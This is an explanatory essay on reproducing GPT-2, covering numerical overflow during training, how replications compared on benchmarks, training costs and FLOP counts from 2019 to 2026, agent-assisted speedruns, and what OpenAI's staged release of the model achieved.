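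The team's logs showed that numbers in the attention blocks were growing too large. An attention head compares two positions by multiplying two lists of 64 numbers in pairs and adding up the products. The usual 16-bit format can't hold anything above 65,504. If every number in both lists reaches 32, the sum is

64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536

and the calculation overflows. In 32-bit format the same model trained without trouble.

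Other researchers advised the team to adjust its settings, but changing the learning rate, the values for Adam and the amount of weight decay (a steady pull on the parameters toward zero) did not help. Mesh-TensorFlow's code did this multiplication in 32-bit format by default. Megatron-LM's code did so too, and also divided one of the two lists by the layer's number. After the Stanford team adopted both measures, it could train reliably, though some of its finished runs still showed signs of numerical trouble.

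Neither fix was common knowledge, and the team complained that papers often leave out such choices. A published learning rate could make training crash when used in slightly different code. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2024) later reproduced the growth of attention values in small models, so the problem isn't limited to large ones.

This fault probably did not ruin Leahy's model. TPUs use another 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has the same range as 32-bit numbers but less precision. The developer behind the July 2025 test found that on GPUs the usual 16-bit format produced useless weights, while bfloat16 worked.

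### A match on one test and a miss on two

One developer tried to reproduce the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 using about 11 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The copy matched OpenAI's model on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible of four endings to a short passage, but not on LAMBADA or WikiText. Another copy, *gpt2-124m-fineweb*, had a similar result with 7.3 billion tokens from the same collection.

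| Copy and test | Copy | OpenAI's small model |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, HellaSwag accuracy | 28.8% | 28.7% |
| July 2025, WikiText perplexity | 52.1 | 42.5 |
| *gpt2-124m-fineweb*, HellaSwag accuracy (adjusted for length) | 29.7% | 29.6% |
| *gpt2-124m-fineweb*, LAMBADA accuracy | 23.2% | 32.6% |

The match on HellaSwag is weak evidence that the two models are equally good. Both score only about four points above the 25% expected from guessing, so a worse model would not score much lower.

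Test preparation can't explain the shortfall on WikiText, because the developer ran both models through the same program with the same 512-token limit. The cause must lie in the training, and the small Transformer in *Backpack Language Models* shows that matching OpenAI's small model doesn't require an undisclosed method. It scored 34.9% on OpenAI's version of LAMBADA and 42.2 on WikiText, about level with OpenAI's small model in the table, though the test settings may have differed slightly. Its developers trained it on OpenWebText, and for nearly five times as many tokens as the July 2025 copy. Either the dataset or the longer training could have closed the gap.

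The choice of data could plausibly explain the LAMBADA result in particular. LAMBADA's passages come from novels, and a filter that selects educational pages probably removes a lot of stories and dialogue. The July 2025 developer also trained a second model on OpenWebText. Its loss curves were almost the same as with FineWeb-Edu, and it scored slightly lower on HellaSwag, at 27.5%. Scores for that model on LAMBADA and WikiText would help separate the effect of the data from that of training length, but the published comparison covers only HellaSwag.

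### A lower loss and worse answers

A copy can also beat GPT-2 at prediction and still be less useful. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, the blogger Giles Thomas (2026) describes a model he trained at home on one graphics card. Its loss on a sample of web text was 3.944, compared with 3.500 for OpenAI's small GPT-2 model. Further runs, many of them testing a single change, eventually lowered the loss to 3.419.

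In a later series, *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (2026), Thomas trained each model a little further on example questions and answers, then had GPT 5.5 mark its replies to new questions out of 100. OpenAI's small model scored about 26, while his copy with the lower loss scored about 18.

Thomas's copies had two advantages in the loss test, so beating OpenAI's loss is weaker evidence of a better model than it seems. They were trained on FineWeb, which also supplied the test text, while OpenAI's model was not. They were also larger, with 163 million parameters, because they use separate vocabulary tables for input and output, while GPT-2 uses one table for both.

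Thomas first suspected the length of training, since he had used only 3.2 billion tokens. Thomas doubled that in two ways:

| Training | Loss | Mark out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 billion tokens | 3.419 | 17.5 |
| 6.4 billion different tokens | 3.325 | 18.8 |
| the same 3.2 billion tokens twice | 3.326 | 18.5 |
| OpenAI's small model | 3.500 | 25.7 |

The extra training clearly lowered the loss, and a second pass through old text helped as much as new text. The scores barely changed, however, and Thomas treats differences of a point or two as noise. Training length could still explain the gap with GPT-2, since OpenAI's model probably saw at least ten times as many tokens as any of his. Dropout seems a less likely explanation, because the one comparable copy he trained with it did no better than those without it.

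That leaves the training data as a serious candidate. Two of Thomas's earlier models, trained on FineWeb-Edu, had the worst losses, above 4.1, yet their marks of about 17.5 matched those of copies that predicted the test text far better. GPT-2 may likewise have learned something from pages Reddit users had voted for that models learn less well from a general web crawl. Training the same model on OpenWebText would test this fairly directly.

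## What the training runs cost, then and now

Thomas could train his small copies on one graphics card, but a full-size model in 2019 took hundreds of processors for a week or more. Comparing the published costs of those runs is misleading, because Grover-Mega is listed at $25,000 and GPT-2 at $43,000, even though Grover-Mega used twice as much machine time.

### Two prices for the same hour

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, priced GPT-2's training at between $12,902 and $43,008. They took the length of the run, 168 hours on 32 TPUs, from GPT-2's creators on Reddit. Both ends of the range describe that one run. Google charged $8 an hour for a third-generation TPU, or $2.40 if the customer accepted that Google might take it back at any moment. Each TPU has eight cores, so the full price was $1 per core-hour and the discount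 price was $0.30:

32 TPUs × 8 cores × 168 hours = 43,008 core-hours

43,008 × $1.00 = $43,008

43,008 × $0.30 = $12,902

Karpathy's estimate of $43,000 assumes the same number of hours at the full price. He also relies on a Reddit thread from 2019, so his figure is not independent evidence that the run lasted a week.

Grover-Mega also trained on 256 cores, for two weeks, or 86,016 core-hours. Zellers and colleagues calculated a cost of about $25,800 at the discount price and rounded it down. At full price, the run would have cost $86,000, twice as much as GPT-2.

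The Brown students' $50,000 lies between Grover's two prices. If they trained for as long as the Grover team, that works out to about $0.58 per core-hour. If they calculated the cost at the full price and trained on 256 cores, their run lasted about eight days.

NVIDIA trained its largest model on 512 V100 GPUs for 9.2 days, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. Strubell and colleagues give 2019 cloud prices for the V100 of $0.74 an hour for interruptible use and $2.48 for uninterrupted use. At those prices, the run would have cost an outside customer between $84,000 and $280,000, assuming the rented servers had links as fast as NVIDIA's.

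### Counting the operations

Prices change, so researchers also compare training runs by the arithmetic they require. A simple rule gives the total for a model like GPT-2:

total FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six operations are three multiplications, each followed by an addition. For example, a parameter with the value 3 might receive an input of 2.

- On the way forward, the program multiplies 3 by 2 and adds the result, 6, to the layer's output.
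- On the way back, suppose the error signal at that output is 0.5. The program multiplies it by the parameter and adds 1.5 to the error signal for the layer below.
- It also multiplies the error signal by the input and adds 1 to the parameter's own gradient.

This happens for nearly every parameter and every token. The rule leaves out attention's comparisons between positions, which add about 11% to the computation for GPT-2 and 6% for NVIDIA's model.

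Grover-Mega has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 419 billion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs. NVIDIA's model has 8.3 billion parameters and was trained on 157 billion tokens, which took about 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs. NVIDIA's model is more than five times as large, but its training took only about twice as much computation because it used far fewer tokens.

Shoeybi and colleagues report a higher total of 1.2 × 10²² operations. Most of the difference comes from recomputing activations to save memory, which repeats the forward arithmetic and raises the count to eight operations per parameter per token. The total is then 1.04 × 10²², or 1.1 × 10²² with attention included. The rest of the difference may come from NVIDIA's method. Multiplying its top measured speed of 15.1 petaFLOPs per second by 9.2 days gives 1.2 × 10²², so if NVIDIA calculated it this way, any pause or slower stretch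 during the run would make the reported total too high.

GPT-2's total depends on how long OpenAI trained it. The table's range runs from Karpathy's figure of 100 billion tokens to the estimate of 210 billion based on Grover's speed.

| Run | Processor time | Discount price | Full price | Total FLOPs (× 10²¹) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 43,000 core-hours | $13,000 | $43,000 | 0.9 to 2.0 |
| Grover-Mega | 86,000 core-hours | $26,000 | $86,000 | 3.8 |
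| Leahy's model, if it took exactly a week | 86,000 core-hours | $26,000 | $86,000 | unknown |
| OpenGPT-2, if trained like Grover | 86,000 core-hours | $26,000 | $86,000 | 3.8 |
| CTRL | 86,000 core-hours | $26,000 | $86,000 | about 4.1 |
| GPT2-ML, first model, at Grover's speed | 11,000 core-hours | $3,200 | $11,000 | about 0.5 |
| NVIDIA's model | 113,000 GPU-hours | $84,000 | $280,000 | 7.8 |

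The cost of a TPU run varies by a factor of 3.3 depending on which price is used. GPT-2's machine time differs from that of each English-language copy by a smaller factor.

TPUs were also cheaper for this work. At full prices, 10¹⁸ operations cost about $23 in Grover's run and $36 in NVIDIA's, not counting repeated operations. Strubell and colleagues found a similar gap for BERT, which cost up to $12,571 to train on V100s and up to $6,912 on second-generation TPUs.

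### What the price of one run leaves out

A published price normally covers only the successful run, not the attempts before it. Strubell and colleagues went through the complete logs from developing one of their own programs, which analyses sentence structure. Training the model once cost between $52 and $175. The 4,789 training jobs they ran over six months cost between $103,000 and $350,000 in total, about 2,000 times as much.

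Nobody could have done 2,000 full training runs of GPT-2, and a team that copies a finished design has much less to test. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020) allows for two configurations and ten runs of each, which it calls a "somewhat modest upper bound". Twenty runs of GPT-2 would have cost $860,000 at the full price. The $500,000 that some readers remembered from an early version of the Brown students' post would have paid for ten of the students' runs.

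Data and labour were additional costs. The Grover team spent $10,000 collecting its news articles. Leahy spent about €500 on his text, but his 200 hours of work would have been worth $10,000 at $50 an hour.

Few of these teams paid the cloud price in cash. Google lent processors to Leahy, the Brown students and Zhang. If the table's figures are right, those three loans were worth about $55,000 at the discount price and $180,000 at the full price. They probably cost Google much less, since the processors might otherwise have stood idle. In Strubell and colleagues' project, electricity cost less than a tenth of the lowest cloud price. The Grover paper also acknowledges Google Cloud credits, and the team paid the $10,000 for its data in Amazon credits. NVIDIA used its own machines.

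Strubell and colleagues thought it unhealthy for academics to depend on companies for computing power. They calculated that buying the graphics cards for their six-month project would have cost $145,000, about half the on-demand cloud price, and the cards could have been reused for the next project. They wanted governments to fund a shared computing centre for researchers. Google's loans of processors met some of the same need in 2019, but Google decided who got them and for how long.

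### The same model for $672

In July 2024 Karpathy trained a model of GPT-2's full size and design in 24 hours for $672, on a single server with eight H100 GPUs. Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024), a summary of his post, attributes this to better hardware, software and data. He used llm.c, a training program he had written in C and CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs. Willison reported that Karpathy had used it two months earlier to train the 124-million-parameter version for about $20.

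This is the fairest price to compare with OpenAI's, because Karpathy built the same network. At full cloud prices, the cost had fallen by a factor of 64 in five years. But Karpathy trained his model on FineWeb-Edu instead of a version of WebText, and he warned that his tests were not comprehensive and that llm.c was not yet perfectly tuned or stable. His main evidence that the model matched GPT-2 was its accuracy on HellaSwag.

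### GPT-2's score for $73, and then $40

By January 2026, Karpathy could train a model that beat GPT-2's score on a set of tests in 3.04 hours on the same kind of server, for $73 at about $24 an hour. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* describes the program, nanochat, and reports that the cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 every year.

The target was CORE, an average over 22 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language, which is adjusted so that random guessing scores zero. OpenAI's largest GPT-2 scores 0.2565, and Karpathy's January model scored 0.2585. That model is not a replication, because Karpathy changed much of the design:

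- It has 24 layers, half as many as GPT-2.
- Three layers out of every four look back only 1,024 tokens, and the fourth looks back 2,048.
- Alternate layers add numbers from extra vocabulary tables. A lookup needs almost no arithmetic, so these tables add about 150 million parameters at nearly no cost, and the rule of six operations does not apply to them.
- A newer optimizer, Muon, replaces Adam for the weight matrices. It evens out each update, so that a few strong directions in the gradient do not crowd out the others.

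An average score can also hide weaknesses. Training on FineWeb-Edu's educational pages should help most on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The model may still not write as well as GPT-2, since doing well on one measure does not guarantee doing well on others, as Thomas found with loss. For $73, the model reaches GPT-2's average test score, which is a looser standard than the perplexity comparison the Brown students used.

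Karpathy opened a public leaderboard for beating GPT-2's score on eight H100s. The costs below assume $24 an hour throughout.

| Date in 2026 | Hours | Cost | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | $73 | starting point |
| 2 February | 2.91 | $70 | some arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, and 26 layers |
| 5 February | 2.76 | $66 | batches of 1 million tokens |
| 4 March | 2.02 | $48 | ClimbMix, a dataset from NVIDIA, in place of FineWeb-Edu |
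| by 11 March | 1.80 | $43 | about 20 changes found by AI agents |
| 14 March | 1.65 | $40 | more changes from the same automated search |

RepoPilot, a site that summarizes software projects, lists the 1.65-hour record, which still stood in June, according to *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (2026). At full price, the record run is about 1,100 times cheaper than GPT-2 was. On processors that the provider can take back, a run costs closer to $15, compared with $12,902 for GPT-2 on the same terms, which is a similar drop.

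These prices also exclude experiments, but those have become cheap too. Karpathy tests many ideas on a 12-layer model that trains in about five minutes for about $2. Not all of them work at full size. He had to retune one optimizer setting on a larger model, and concluded that tuning at small scale does not transfer.

### Improvements found by AI agents

For the two March records after the change of dataset, Karpathy let AI agents edit the training code, run it and keep the changes that helped. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) describes the first round, which lasted two days. Among other things, the agents found that the attention code lacked a scaling factor and that nothing kept the values in the extra vocabulary tables from growing too large. Karpathy had missed both problems when he tuned the program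 by hand. Together the two rounds cut training time by 18%.

Agents have also worked on an older contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people race to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss on web text, again on a server with eight H100s. By March 2026 the contest had produced 77 records, four of which credited an AI agent alongside a human. One agent discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for months.

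Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports a larger trial from August 2026, on a version of the contest limited to the optimizer. Eighteen AI models made 153 attempts without human help. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, and the next best closed 54%. The models may well have seen published solutions to similar problems in their training data, so the trial is weak evidence of their originality. Their work can still be good value, because people had already found most of the easy improvements, and by mid-2026 each further 1% cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour, far more than the training run itself.

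The speedrun record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 39.9 seconds before October 2026. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) then cut it to 6.7 seconds, or about 4 cents of machine time at $24 an hour. Brunborg used the server's idle CPUs to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text, listing which tokens most often follow each short sequence. The model receives these as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

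The method works especially well on passages that also appear in the table's text. On extracts from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*, among others, the loss fell from between 3.4 and 4.6 to between 0.03 and 0.19, which means the model's typical probability for the correct next token rose from between 1% and 3% to more than 80%. But most of the overall gain came from ordinary phrases such as birthday wishes. The record is legitimate, but it is a poor guide to the cost of training GPT-2, because a model that looks up its predictions may reach the same loss without the same abilities.

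### Where the saving came from

Nobody has measured how much of the fall in cost since 2019 is due to each of hardware, data, method and software, but two people have estimated it. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach) starts from $50,000 in 2019 and ends with the $672 run of 2024. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) breaks down Karpathy's 600-fold reduction.

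Gundlach's figure for hardware is probably too high. Gundlach assumes that an H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second, a speed that NVIDIA quotes for matrices in which half the entries are zero. The peak is half that for the ordinary matrices in these runs. Gundlach also assumes that GPT-2 was trained on 100 billion tokens. The middle column uses the corrected H100 speed, a starting figure of $43,000 and the estimate of 210 billion tokens.

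| Source of the saving | Gundlach, to 2024 | Recalculated, to 2024 | Byrnes, to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 11× | 5.4× | 6× |
| Better data, or less of it | 3× | 7× | 8× |
| Better learning methods | not separated | none, as the design was the same | 5× |
| More efficient software | 2.25× | 1.7× | 2.5× |
| Total | 74× | 64× | 600× |

With that correction, the two estimates for hardware nearly agree, and hardware accounts for well under half of the fall in cost on a multiplicative scale. The split between data and software depends on how long OpenAI trained GPT-2. If the model processed only 100 billion tokens in training, the recalculated factors become about 3.3 for data and 3.6 for software. Gundlach acknowledges that the 2019 token count could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Byrnes wrote his post quickly, says he is no expert on the subject,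 and offers his factors only as one plausible combination that multiplies to 600.

"Better data" can mean higher-quality text or more text that the model hasn't already seen. Karpathy's 2024 model needed fewer than 30 billion tokens to match GPT-2 on HellaSwag. Some of that saving comes from the quality of FineWeb-Edu, which Gundlach thinks is worth a factor of 2 to 4, and the rest comes from not repeating the same pages many times. OpenAI had only 40 GB of text and went through it repeatedly, so it might have trained GPT-2 for much less by collecting more pages of the same kind.

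The leaderboard's numbers cover a shorter period but are more reliable, because the machine and the target stayed the same. Between January and March 2026, changing the dataset sped up training by a factor of 1.37, the agents' changes by a factor of 1.22, and Karpathy's own changes in February by a factor of 1.10.

The speedrun also keeps its data fixed, so its gains come from method and software. Gundlach found that nearly all the improvement up to early 2026 came from doing less arithmetic, and that doing the same arithmetic faster contributed a factor of only about 1.1. Karpathy's starting program was already efficient, though, so we can infer little from this about the years before 2024. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has warned that some of its tricks may fail on larger models.

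### What a larger budget buys

Developers have spent much of the saving on larger models. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes a 3.8-billion-parameter model that Vergnes trained on his own in the evenings, finishing on eight rented B200 GPUs. Training on 65 billion tokens took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, probably close to what OpenAI used for GPT-2, but cost $998 instead of $43,000. The model scored 0.384 on CORE, well above GPT-2's 0.2565.

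Companies at the frontier have raised their spending much faster than prices have fallen. Google trained the 11-billion-parameter T5 within a year of GPT-2's announcement. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* puts a single T5 run at well above $1.3 million at list price, or 30 times as much as GPT-2. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $100 million to train, according to 3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. That is about 2,300 times the full price of GPT-2 in 2019, and 2.5 million times the price of matching GPT-2's CORE score in March 2026. Byrnes writes that by 2026 AI companies were spending billions of dollars a year on training data written by human experts, whereas the Grover team had collected all of its text for $10,000.

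## How quickly the ability spread, and what withholding achieved

Training a model like GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, which was beyond most individuals but within the budget of many laboratories. Other teams announced models of its size less than four months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. Six months after OpenAI's announcement, anyone could download a model nearly as good, but OpenAI withheld the original for another 75 days.

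### From announcement to open download

Some of the 2019 teams published their models months after training them. The table measures time from 14 February, when OpenAI announced GPT-2.

| Model | Announced | Lag | Free for anyone to download | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega | late May | 3½ months | 17 September | 7 months |
| Leahy's model | 6 June | under 4 months | after GPT-2's full release | over 8½ months |
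| NVIDIA's 8.3-billion-parameter model | 13 August | 6 months | withheld | |
| OpenGPT-2 | 22 August | 6 months | 22 August | 6 months |
| CTRL | September | 7 months | September | 7 months |
| GPT2-ML | November | nearly 9 months | November | nearly 9 months |
| GPT-2, full size | 14 February | | 5 November | nearly 9 months |

AI21's HAIM is missing because the date of its full-size version is unknown.

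The announcement dates are only upper limits on how long the work took. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, dates the Grover project from April to late May. The team therefore needed about two months, and much of its lag behind GPT-2 had passed before it started work. That fits Howard's forecast in February of at least a couple of months. A New York University professor had told reporters that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results in a month or two. Leahy came closest to testing that claim. He worked alone for about two months with twice as many processors as OpenAI, and his model was worse than the smallest GPT-2.

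Shevlane estimates that it took about four to seven months before a malicious actor could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. The range probably depends on which model one counts as similar. Grover-Mega was available on request from the end of May, and Zellers checked applicants mainly by searching for their names on Google. CTRL came out in September. OpenGPT-2 is the best match because its scores were close to GPT-2's. Its makers published it 189 days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for 264 days, so a similar model was publicly available for the last 75 of them.

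### What the teams borrowed

Shevlane describes a trained model, crudely, as the sum of code, data and computing power. Most of the 2019 teams got at least one of these from somebody else.

| Project | Code | Text | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | its own, with GPT-2's design and vocabulary | a public web archive | Google's TPUs, partly on credits |
| Leahy's model | OpenAI's model code and his own training code | pages from someone else's list of Reddit links | Google's TPUs, on loan |
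| OpenGPT-2 | Grover's training code and OpenAI's tokenizer | pages collected with a public scraping program | Google's TPUs, on loan |
| CTRL | its own | many sources, some collected with a public scraping program | Google's TPUs |
| GPT2-ML | Grover's training code and BERT's tokenizer | two public collections | Google's TPUs, on loan |
| NVIDIA's model | its own, with GPT-2's vocabulary | public scraping programs and Grover's news articles, among others | its own GPUs |

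The underlying knowledge was public before GPT-2 existed. Google had introduced the Transformer in 2017, and GPT-2 lowered the record perplexity on WikiText-103 by only 0.8 points. One critic mocked the idea that this margin made the model dangerous. On 29 January 2019, about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Google researchers wrote in a post that their model, Transformer-XL, might lead to programs that generate realistic long articles. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said the post helped push OpenAI to act because others were about to start discussing the same thing.

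The code spread in two steps. Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI's public files, which specified the network, were "basically 80% of what you need". He still had to write the code that reads the data and trains the network, and he did not succeed. The Grover team published the missing training code in May, and the Brown students and Zhang both built on it. Anyone who wanted the training text could start from one of the public scraping programs.

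The skill needed to replicate GPT-2 spread less completely than the code. Leahy thought most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done what he did, given the same machines. His own result counts against this. However, Zellers told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right and could have done far better with another month and more money for data.

Ownership of the processors hardly spread. Apart from NVIDIA, every team in the table used Google's machines, and three of them depended on a loan programme, the TensorFlow Research Cloud. Leahy had "basically given up" because his borrowed TPUs had too little memory. When the programme's staff emailed to ask for feedback on the hardware, he sent a detailed reply and mentioned that he was trying to replicate GPT-2 and would need a much larger group of processors. They offered him one.

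The Brown students applied through the programme's website without success, then got their processors after finding someone at the university who knew the head of the team. According to Gokaslan, Google's staff were happy to help but asked the students to release the model quietly, because they did not want a news story about Google handing out "lots of dangerous compute".

Google had a commercial reason to lend its TPUs. Moving a training program from TPUs to another company's chips takes work, so a published model that runs on TPUs attracts later users who will pay to use them. Gokaslan called GPT-2 "really good marketing" for TPUs. For some months, until NVIDIA published Megatron-LM in August, such a model was much easier to train on TPUs than on any other hardware.

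Google could probably have stopped Leahy and the Brown students by refusing them free computing time, but that would have extended OpenAI's lead by only a few weeks, because Salesforce published CTRL in September. To keep a model of this kind off the internet for much longer, Google would also have had to turn away paying customers.

### What OpenAI knew about other groups

In August, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken since February with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It did not name them or explain what it counted as a replication. Few of the teams that had gone public by then fit that description, so the number probably includes companies or laboratories that never announced their models. If so, some people outside OpenAI may have had a working replication earlier than the public announcements suggest.

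According to the same post, nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size, but OpenGPT-2 appeared within days. The Brown students behind it had never discussed their release with OpenAI's policy staff. The Grover team and Salesforce also did not contact OpenAI before their first releases. Leahy did contact OpenAI, and only he changed his mind about releasing his model.

Solaiman and colleagues admitted in November that they had been "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts". Research groups tend to keep results private until they publish a paper, and are often bound by confidentiality agreements. OpenAI was also unsure whom to approach at other organizations, or how two laboratories should discuss unreleased systems. It therefore had to time its own releases without knowing how close other groups were to replicating GPT-2.

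Shevlane argues that the structure of the field makes this kind of delay hard to organize. In 2020, one large machine-learning conference accepted more than 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organizations. More than half came only from universities, which have little power to stop a researcher from publishing. Progress comes in small steps, so most of what a replicator needs is already published, and a model called dangerous is an attractive subject for a paper. It is therefore surprising that any group held back. Zellers thought Grover was safe to release, but the team still held back, partly because a full release might "rub people the wrong way".

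### OpenAI's reasons in November

By November, Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy. OpenAI had described its method and published smaller versions, so motivated people could replicate the results whether or not it released the rest.

The November announcement gave more weight to other evidence. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's news stories out of 10:

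| Model that wrote the story | Credibility |
|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI saw little extra danger in the last 0.19 points. By this measure, OpenAI's own release of the 774-million-parameter version had already made about three quarters of the gain over the 355-million-parameter model public by the end of August.

OpenAI had also "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people discussing misuse soon after the February announcement, which they attributed to press coverage, but the discussion had declined by mid-May. The participants seemed to know little about machine learning. Some people discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the staff found nobody writing code or instructions for doing so.

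OpenAI wrote that finishing the schedule would also give other developers a complete example of a staged release. Cameron told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision too.

### Whether replication made withholding pointless

Some researchers had predicted that others would copy GPT-2 so quickly that withholding it was futile. They were right about governments and well-funded groups, which could have hired a capable engineer and rented the processors at any time after February. *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public catalogue of failures in AI systems, presents the Brown students' work as proof that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have replicated GPT-2 and misused it before defenders were ready. AVID files the case under "model theft", although the two students trained their model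 from scratch with published tools.

The argument is much weaker for people who can download a model but not train one. Solaiman and colleagues divided possible attackers into three tiers by skill and resources, and expected staged release to affect mainly the lower two. Those people went without the full model, or anything close to it, for about six months. Shevlane therefore calls the staged release "a partial success".

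Withholding GPT-2 may also have encouraged people to copy it. Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy work in 2019 and later co-founded its competitor Anthropic, came to suspect that an ordinary release would have led to fewer replications, because fewer people would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong (Clark 2024, *Import AI 375*). Leahy's account supports this. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had made GPT-2 "a myth" and that putting something off limits made it more enticing to someone like him. The Brown students also presented their copy as a demonstration that OpenAI's strategy could not work.

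Clark's explanation is less convincing for the other projects. NVIDIA wanted to show what its GPUs could do, Zhang wanted a model that wrote Chinese, and the Grover and Salesforce teams wanted more control over the text than GPT-2 offered. Even if Clark is right about all of them, the extra copies did not cancel out the delay, because an open release in February would have made the full model available to everyone six months earlier.

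### What the delay was for

OpenAI's defenders can answer that it only wanted time. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the nine months gave OpenAI time to study the risks as the models grew, researchers time to prepare defences, and the public time to become a little more sceptical of what it read. OpenAI got most of that time, although it had not set nine months as a target in February.

It is less clear whether people used the months of delay well. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside research groups, each after "extensive negotiation". The partners had to report every four weeks and submit any paper to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds. The Grover team used a simple application form and shared its largest model with more than 30 groups in under four months.

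In May, OpenAI published samples of GPT-2's writing and a simple detector, which defenders without an agreement could use. The detector recognized the largest model's text with 74% accuracy, or 93% when the program had chosen each token from the 40 most likely. OpenAI released a much better detector, built on RoBERTa, together with the full model in November, so defenders could not use it to prepare beforehand. Nobody seems to have measured whether the public became more sceptical.

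OpenAI also wanted researchers to start changing how they published, an aim it could pursue whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous. Cameron told Shevlane that the decision was partly "a symbolic thing". AI was advancing quickly, he said, and researchers would not be ready when it mattered unless they started changing their practices while doing so "will seem like a big joke". This is close to the argument that persuaded Leahy. It makes the replications more damaging than the six-month figure alone would lead one to think, because each open release went against the new norm. But Hugging Face, AI21 and, at first, the Grover team published less than they could have, and Salesforce had outsiders review CTRL before release. In August, *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, suggested that staged release might be what well-meaning researchers needed to stay a step ahead.

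### Whether the fear was misplaced

OpenAI found little misuse in 2019, but that is weak evidence that the full model was harmless, because the public had only the smaller versions for nearly all of that time. OpenAI also could not observe the most capable attackers, and Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

Clark writes that every misuse OpenAI had listed did eventually happen, mostly with much better systems released far later, and that the effects have so far been less serious than he had expected. The most disruptive use, mass-producing low-grade text to make money online, was not on OpenAI's list.

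Clark thinks OpenAI went wrong by imagining what an evil version of itself would do, since few organizations have that much skill. Misuse became common only once products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy for anyone to use. Solaiman and colleagues had raised this risk in 2019 but could not say when it would arrive. Clark also regrets that OpenAI had run few experiments to support its warnings. For example, it had tested whether readers believed machine-written news, but not whether GPT-2 could impersonate a person.

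OpenAI was largely right about the kinds of misuse but wrong about the timing, and the case for withholding a particular model depends on the timing. If the harm was years away, a six-month delay in 2019 prevented little of it. But OpenAI could not have known this in February, and it lost mainly goodwill by waiting.

Clark wrote that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. He put GPT-2's original cost at $100,000, double a public estimate, and its 2024 cost at $250 to $500. Karpathy's full-size run a month later suggests the cost fell less, by a factor of 64. Clark's argument holds with either number, but it applies to permanent control. OpenAI wanted control for only months, and the price hardly moved in that time.

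### EleutherAI and the wait for an open GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and offered access only through an API, a service that runs the model on the company's own machines. It published no weights, not even for a smaller version. Later that year Leahy, who had kept his GPT-2 private in 2019 to support a habit of caution, founded EleutherAI with others. He helped lead the online collective's effort to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, which was the best-known attempt to copy the model.

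GPT-3 took much longer to copy than GPT-2. Ben Cottier studied the spread of GPT-3 and eight similar models in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022).

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Another group had trained a comparable or better model | 3½ months (Grover) | 7 months (DeepMind's Gopher) |
| Outsiders could obtain the weights of a comparable model | 6 months (OpenGPT-2) | 23 months (Meta's OPT-175B) |

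The figure of 23 months understates how long it took to replicate GPT-3. Meta gave the weights of OPT-175B only to researchers it approved. Cottier counted the model as equal to GPT-3 because it scored only about 2% lower on average across 14 tests, but he later accepted that it was very likely much worse overall. EleutherAI's largest model, with 20 billion parameters, used about a sixth of GPT-3's computation and performed significantly worse.

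Cottier found that access to computing power was the main obstacle, followed by expertise. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, at least 150 times as many as GPT-2. He estimated that the final run cost $12 million, or $49 million including trial runs. A loan the size of Google's to Leahy would have covered a tiny part of that. In the two years after GPT-3's publication, no student or university group is known to have built a similar model alone. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model like it from that period came from a company with more than $10 million and a focus on machine learning, or from a partnership with one.

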